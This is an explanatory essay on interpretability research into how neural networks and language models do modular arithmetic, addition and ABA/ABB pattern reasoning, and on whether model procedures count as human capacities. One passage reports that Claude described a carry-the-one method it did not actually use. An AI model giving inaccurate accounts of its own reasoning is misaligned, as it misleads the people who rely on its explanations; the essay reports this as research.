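Other networks learned the same task differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two small transformers trained on a clock with 59 numbers. One had ordinary attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token draws on the others, and it used rotation. In the other, the researchers held attention constant. This network also placed the numbers on circles, but it took the midpoint between the two numbers and worked out the answer from the midpoint's direction.

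For example, on a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of all pairs of hours that add up to 6 lie on the line from 3 o'clock to 9 o'clock, so that line stands for the answer 6.

| Sum | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 1 + 5 = 6 | 3 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 8 + 10 = 6 | 9 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | none | 0 |

Unlike rotation, the method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. Their midpoint is then the centre, which has no direction, so 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 look the same.

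Zhong and colleagues found this weakness when they removed some of each network's circles. With one circle, the midpoint network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and it failed completely when the two numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. The rotation network got every sum right with three circles. In an intact network, the other circles compensate where one fails, so an ordinary test would reveal little of the difference.

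Rotation requires multiplying one input by the other, while the midpoint method needs only absolute values, so the two finished networks differ in kind. But when Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched sharply from one method to the other. In the design that produced both, the difference therefore comes from crossing a threshold, as it did with induction heads.

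McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two methods are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to an ancient result about remainders. Of the numbers from 0 to 90, 13 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 (3, 10, 17 and so on), and seven leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 (10, 23, 36 and so on). Only 10 is on both lists. In the networks, each circle similarly narrows the answer to a rough group of numbers, and only the right answer fits all the groups well. On this view, rotation and midpoints are two ways of implementing the same narrowing.

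The two papers are compatible. The networks share an algorithm under McCracken and colleagues' description, but they use different algorithms under Zhong and colleagues' more detailed description.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Large language models learn ordinary addition from text, along with everything else they learn. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One makes a rough estimate, combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get "about 92". The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Since 95 is the number near 92 that ends in 5, the model answers 95.

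When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and the researchers found no sign of it in the calculation they had traced. Claude had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but its way of adding had developed separately during training. A model's description of its own method is therefore weak evidence about that method.

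The last-digit path is more general than a memorised sum. The part that handles 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count up from 1959, so the year was 1995. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which shows that the part helps produce the answer.

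In the earlier multiplication example, a model with no process for carrying failed on new numbers. Claude's addition shows that a different process can make up for a missing component. Claude estimates the sum from the full numbers, so the estimate already includes the ten that a child would carry.

The mechanism also suggests which errors to look for. If the estimate is too far off, the answer should still end in 5 but might be 85 or 105. A child who forgets to carry would also write 85, so that error alone would not distinguish the two methods. Sums without a carry would be more informative, because there is no carry to forget in 32 + 57 = 89, but a bad estimate could still produce 79 or 99.

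Researchers disagree about how other language models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, find that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a circle drawn out into a spiral, and propose that the models add by rotation. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) instead describes a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each favour answers with some property, such as lying in a certain range or matching a pattern of digits. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reviews this and other work and finds no unified account yet. Some of the disagreement may arise because the papers describe the models at different levels. A helix can record both a number's size and its last digit, the two things that Claude's paths combine.

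### Rules that apply to any words

Interpretability researchers have also looked for the process behind abstract reasoning. Taylor Webb, who had defended GPT-3's ability to reason by analogy, worked on one such study, *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave the open model Llama3-70B a kind of problem that psychologists had used with seven-month-old infants. The model saw two examples of a pattern and had to complete a third. After "cat tree cat" and "lamp road lamp", for instance, "fish cup" should continue with "fish", because the pattern is ABA. If the examples had followed ABB, the right answer would have been "cup".

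The researchers chose the words at random, so the model could not rely on familiar combinations, and it was right 95 per cent of the time. Judging variety, the shortcut suspected in pigeons and baboons, wouldn't help either, because both patterns contain two copies of one word and one of another and so have the same entropy, 0.92 bits.

Yang and colleagues traced the model's success to three groups of attention heads, components that move information from one token to another:

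- Heads in early layers mark the last word of each example by its role, A or B, depending on which earlier word it repeats.
- Heads in middle layers use these roles to predict the role of the missing word.
- Heads in late layers find the word that fills this role in the unfinished example.

To test whether the early heads record a word's role or only the word itself, the researchers compared pairs such as "cat tree cat" and "tree cat cat". Both end in "cat", but the word has role A in the first and role B in the second. If a head recorded only the word, copying its activity at that position from one example to the other would change nothing. But copying the activity of certain early heads shifted the model towards the answer the other pattern required. The researchers identified the middle heads with the same kind of comparison.

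Yang and colleagues then switched off the heads that had mattered most in the patching, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. This alone would be weak evidence, since a damaged network might fail at anything. But they had to switch off almost all of the least important heads in the same layers to do as much harm.

These interventions are good evidence that Llama3-70B represents a role separately from the word that fills it. Penn and colleagues thought only humans could do this and doubted that size alone would produce the ability, which Llama's developers had not built in. But repeating an earlier word is a much simpler role than being a container or its contents, and the study covered only two patterns. The patching also used just 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, so it doesn't explain the model's failures. The roles were also not perfectly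 abstract, because the heads' activity still carried some information about the particular words.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) later reported similar processes in other models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. These models represent a rule in much the same way whatever vocabulary expresses it, according to the paper. A larger Qwen3 model spread the process over more layers than one with 8 billion parameters, and the Llama model mixed the stages together more. The models are therefore more alike in what they represent than in what each layer does.

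### The same score from different processes

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns to find out what makes such processes appear. To measure how often an intervention could reverse a network's rule, they subtracted the network's average activity at the third word of many ABA examples and added the average for ABB examples. They counted a flip if the network then gave the answer for the other pattern.

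Networks trained on 100 different words solved new problems, but their answers flipped only 5 per cent of the time, compared with close to 100 per cent for networks trained on 500 words or more. The small-vocabulary networks apparently solved the problems without representing roles. Training them on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate to 95 per cent, and training them for much longer also raised it sharply.

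Li and Webb trained some networks on data in which each word always played the same role, so the words themselves gave away the answer. They then tested the networks with the words' roles reversed. All the networks had done well on problems like those in their training, but those trained on 100 words failed this test, while those trained on a larger vocabulary still succeeded.

A flip shows that a network has a representation of the rule that can be changed, but not how the network calculates it. One type of network had no attention, yet its answers flipped 100 per cent of the time. Li and Webb say it is an open question how this network implements the rule. Even their small transformers reproduced only part of Llama's process. They had heads like Llama's early ones, but applied the rule by rotating their internal representations instead of using middle and late heads.

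### Must a model work as people do?

Claude does not seem to add 36 and 59 the way schools teach addition. Millière and Rathkopf would call it mechanistic chauvinism to conclude that Claude therefore can't really add. In their view, what matters is whether a model has learned a robust strategy that works for new cases, and a model could be better than people at addition while using a very different procedure. They see the same bias in linguists who define grammatical competence by the internal rules they attribute to people. Under that definition, a model that works differently is incompetent however well it uses language.

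This is a good objection to anyone who denies that Claude can add, but not to someone who denies that Claude has the human capacity for addition, if that means the procedure people use. Psychologists who want to use a model to study how children learn arithmetic need the model to add the way people do. Sripada, who argues that models and people share mechanisms as well as errors, also needs this to be true.

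The procedure can also matter to the weaker claim. The schoolbook method works for numbers of any length, so if a model used it, we could expect correct sums at untested lengths, apart from occasional slips. If we find that the model uses another procedure, we lose this reason for confidence, but we haven't shown that the model will fail. We would still have to work out which lengths the other procedure can handle.

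### How finely to describe a capacity

Before asking whether a model has a human capacity, we have to decide which features of the human version are essential. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. For example, people usually feel discomfort when evidence contradicts one of their beliefs. If this discomfort is part of what a belief is, a system without it has no beliefs, however well it represents the world. But if having beliefs requires only making simple assertions, or choosing between actions according to circumstances, then simple chatbots, chess computers and even thermostats have them.

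The same problem arises with addition, where it is easier to check. The table compares a child using the schoolbook method, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a stored list of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

| What "can add" requires | Child | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Stored list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers to two-digit sums | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Building the answer from parts that also serve other sums | Yes | Yes | No |
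| Carrying a ten from one column to the next | Yes | Apparently not | No |
| The same steps in the same order as this child | Yes | No | No |

All three systems share the capacity under the first description, but many other children lack it under the last. Whether Claude and the child differ in kind depends on whether carrying counts as a component of addition or as one way of performing a component that both have.

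A stated purpose can determine which level of comparison is needed. An accountant who only needs two-digit sums can stop at the first row. Someone who wants to predict failures on new numbers needs at least the second, because the list contains no sums with three-digit numbers. A researcher using Claude to study children's mistakes needs the third.

To predict errors on long sums, we need a description that includes the order of the steps and how far ahead the system can look. For example, 2,746 plus 3,253 is 5,999, but 2,746 plus 3,254 is 6,000. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to take the last digits into account before it writes the first. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) cites research by Baeumel and colleagues which found that models look only a short way ahead for carries. A child adding on paper starts from the right and doesn't have this problem. If a model can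 look two digits ahead but needs to look three, the difference is one of degree, because the model needs more of an ability it already has.

*The Shape of Addition* proposes that models represent the carry as a continuous quantity and round it imperfectly to a whole digit. If so, errors should be most common when the sum of the lower digits is close to the threshold for a carry. Describing the model as simply having or lacking a process for carrying would miss this pattern.

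More detail is useful only if it changes the predictions. We need to know whether a network with one circle uses rotation or midpoints in order to predict which pairs of numbers will be hard for it. McCracken and colleagues' more abstract description is enough to predict how many circles networks will learn on a larger clock, because they found that the number grows roughly with the logarithm of the clock's size, whichever method the network uses. Researchers should state their purpose before they look inside a model, because someone who chooses the level of description afterwards can usually get the verdict they want.

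Another option, suggested by Grzankowski and colleagues, is to define a lean version of a mental state and say plainly that we mean only that. A system has beliefs in this sense if it has internal states that represent the world and affect its behaviour as beliefs are supposed to, even if it never feels discomfort. They answer the objection that this makes the claim trivially true by arguing that a good lean definition picks out a real kind of state, which humans also have with further features added. That answer is convincing to the extent that the lean definition supports predictions. Building sums from reusable parts passes this test, since it predicts success on sums the system has never seen.

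### Human categories as a starting point

Every row of the addition table came from thinking about how people add. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start this way, and borrow the philosopher Alexandria Boyle's idea of "investigative kinds". On this view, researchers use a human capacity to decide what to look for first, but a system doesn't have to match it to count as having a capacity. They revise the category as they learn how the system works. For example, someone who looked for carrying in Claude would find an estimate that makes carrying unnecessary. They might then group systems by whether they combine a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit, a category they wouldn't get from schoolbook arithmetic.

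The concepts researchers start with can still limit what they find. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out that most methods begin with a human label, such as truthfulness or refusal, and look for something inside the model that matches it. They argue that models may also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers could locate such a distinction, switch it on and off and measure its effects without being able to say what it means. Pierucci and colleagues also show mathematically that there are more possible distinctions than finite descriptions. This shows that such distinctions are possible, but they agree that experiments are needed to find out whether any trained model uses one.

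If no single human category fits a system, researchers can describe it by a profile on several dimensions. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems as different as single cells, brains, artificial agents and teams of people and AI. One of its spaces has axes for spatial complexity, computational complexity and the role of development. Known systems form clusters with large empty regions between them. Solé and colleagues attribute these gaps to accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of current design, so an empty region does not necessarily mean that nothing could exist there. This supports Adler's warning against inferring a difference in kind from a wide gap.

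Profiles avoid reducing many comparisons to one verdict, but they depend on the choice of axes. An axis such as computational complexity combines many things, so two systems could have the same position on it but different components. Solé and colleagues also place systems only relative to one another, without measured distances. A profile meant to separate kind from degree would have to record which component processes a system has and how much of each. For Claude's addition, it might include accuracy for numbers of each length, the precision of the estimate, the range of contexts in which the last-digit path works, and whether Claude has any process for carrying.

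### Where internal evidence can mislead

Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers may project human processes onto a model when they find something inside it that contributes little to its behavior. The risk is greatest when researchers hoped to find that process. Patching, in which researchers change a network's activity and observe the effect, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the change can push the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

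The choice of mathematical tool can also make similar mechanisms look different. Earlier studies found that networks trained on clock multiplication seemed to use all possible frequencies, while networks trained on addition used only a few, so multiplication appeared to need a different and messier procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that it looked messier because it had been analysed with a tool suited to addition. Analysis with the right tool shows that the networks convert multiplication into addition.

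Arithmetic on a clock with seven numbers shows how multiplication can be converted into addition. On this clock, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, which are the second and third powers, we add 2 and 3 to get the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Before this analysis, researchers comparing the addition and multiplication networks could easily have reported a difference of kind, even though the multiplication networks were also adding.

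Failing to find a process is weaker evidence than finding one. The process may exist in a form that the researchers' tools do not detect, or be spread over several parts that each look unimportant. The evidence that Claude does not carry digits when it adds comes from tracing the calculations behind particular answers, so Claude might still carry when it writes out a long sum step by step.

Researchers know much less about the human side of the comparison. They cannot copy activity from one person's brain to another's in the middle of a sum, so they infer human procedures mostly from patterns in behaviour and coarse brain recordings. Yang and colleagues note that both people and language models reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logic is the same. They suggest that human brains may also handle symbols only approximately, as Llama does, but leave this for future research.

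People also differ in how they add. Many adults add 36 and 59 in their heads by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1. This method begins with a rounded number, as Claude's estimate does. Comparing Claude only with the schoolbook method would make it look less like people than it may be.
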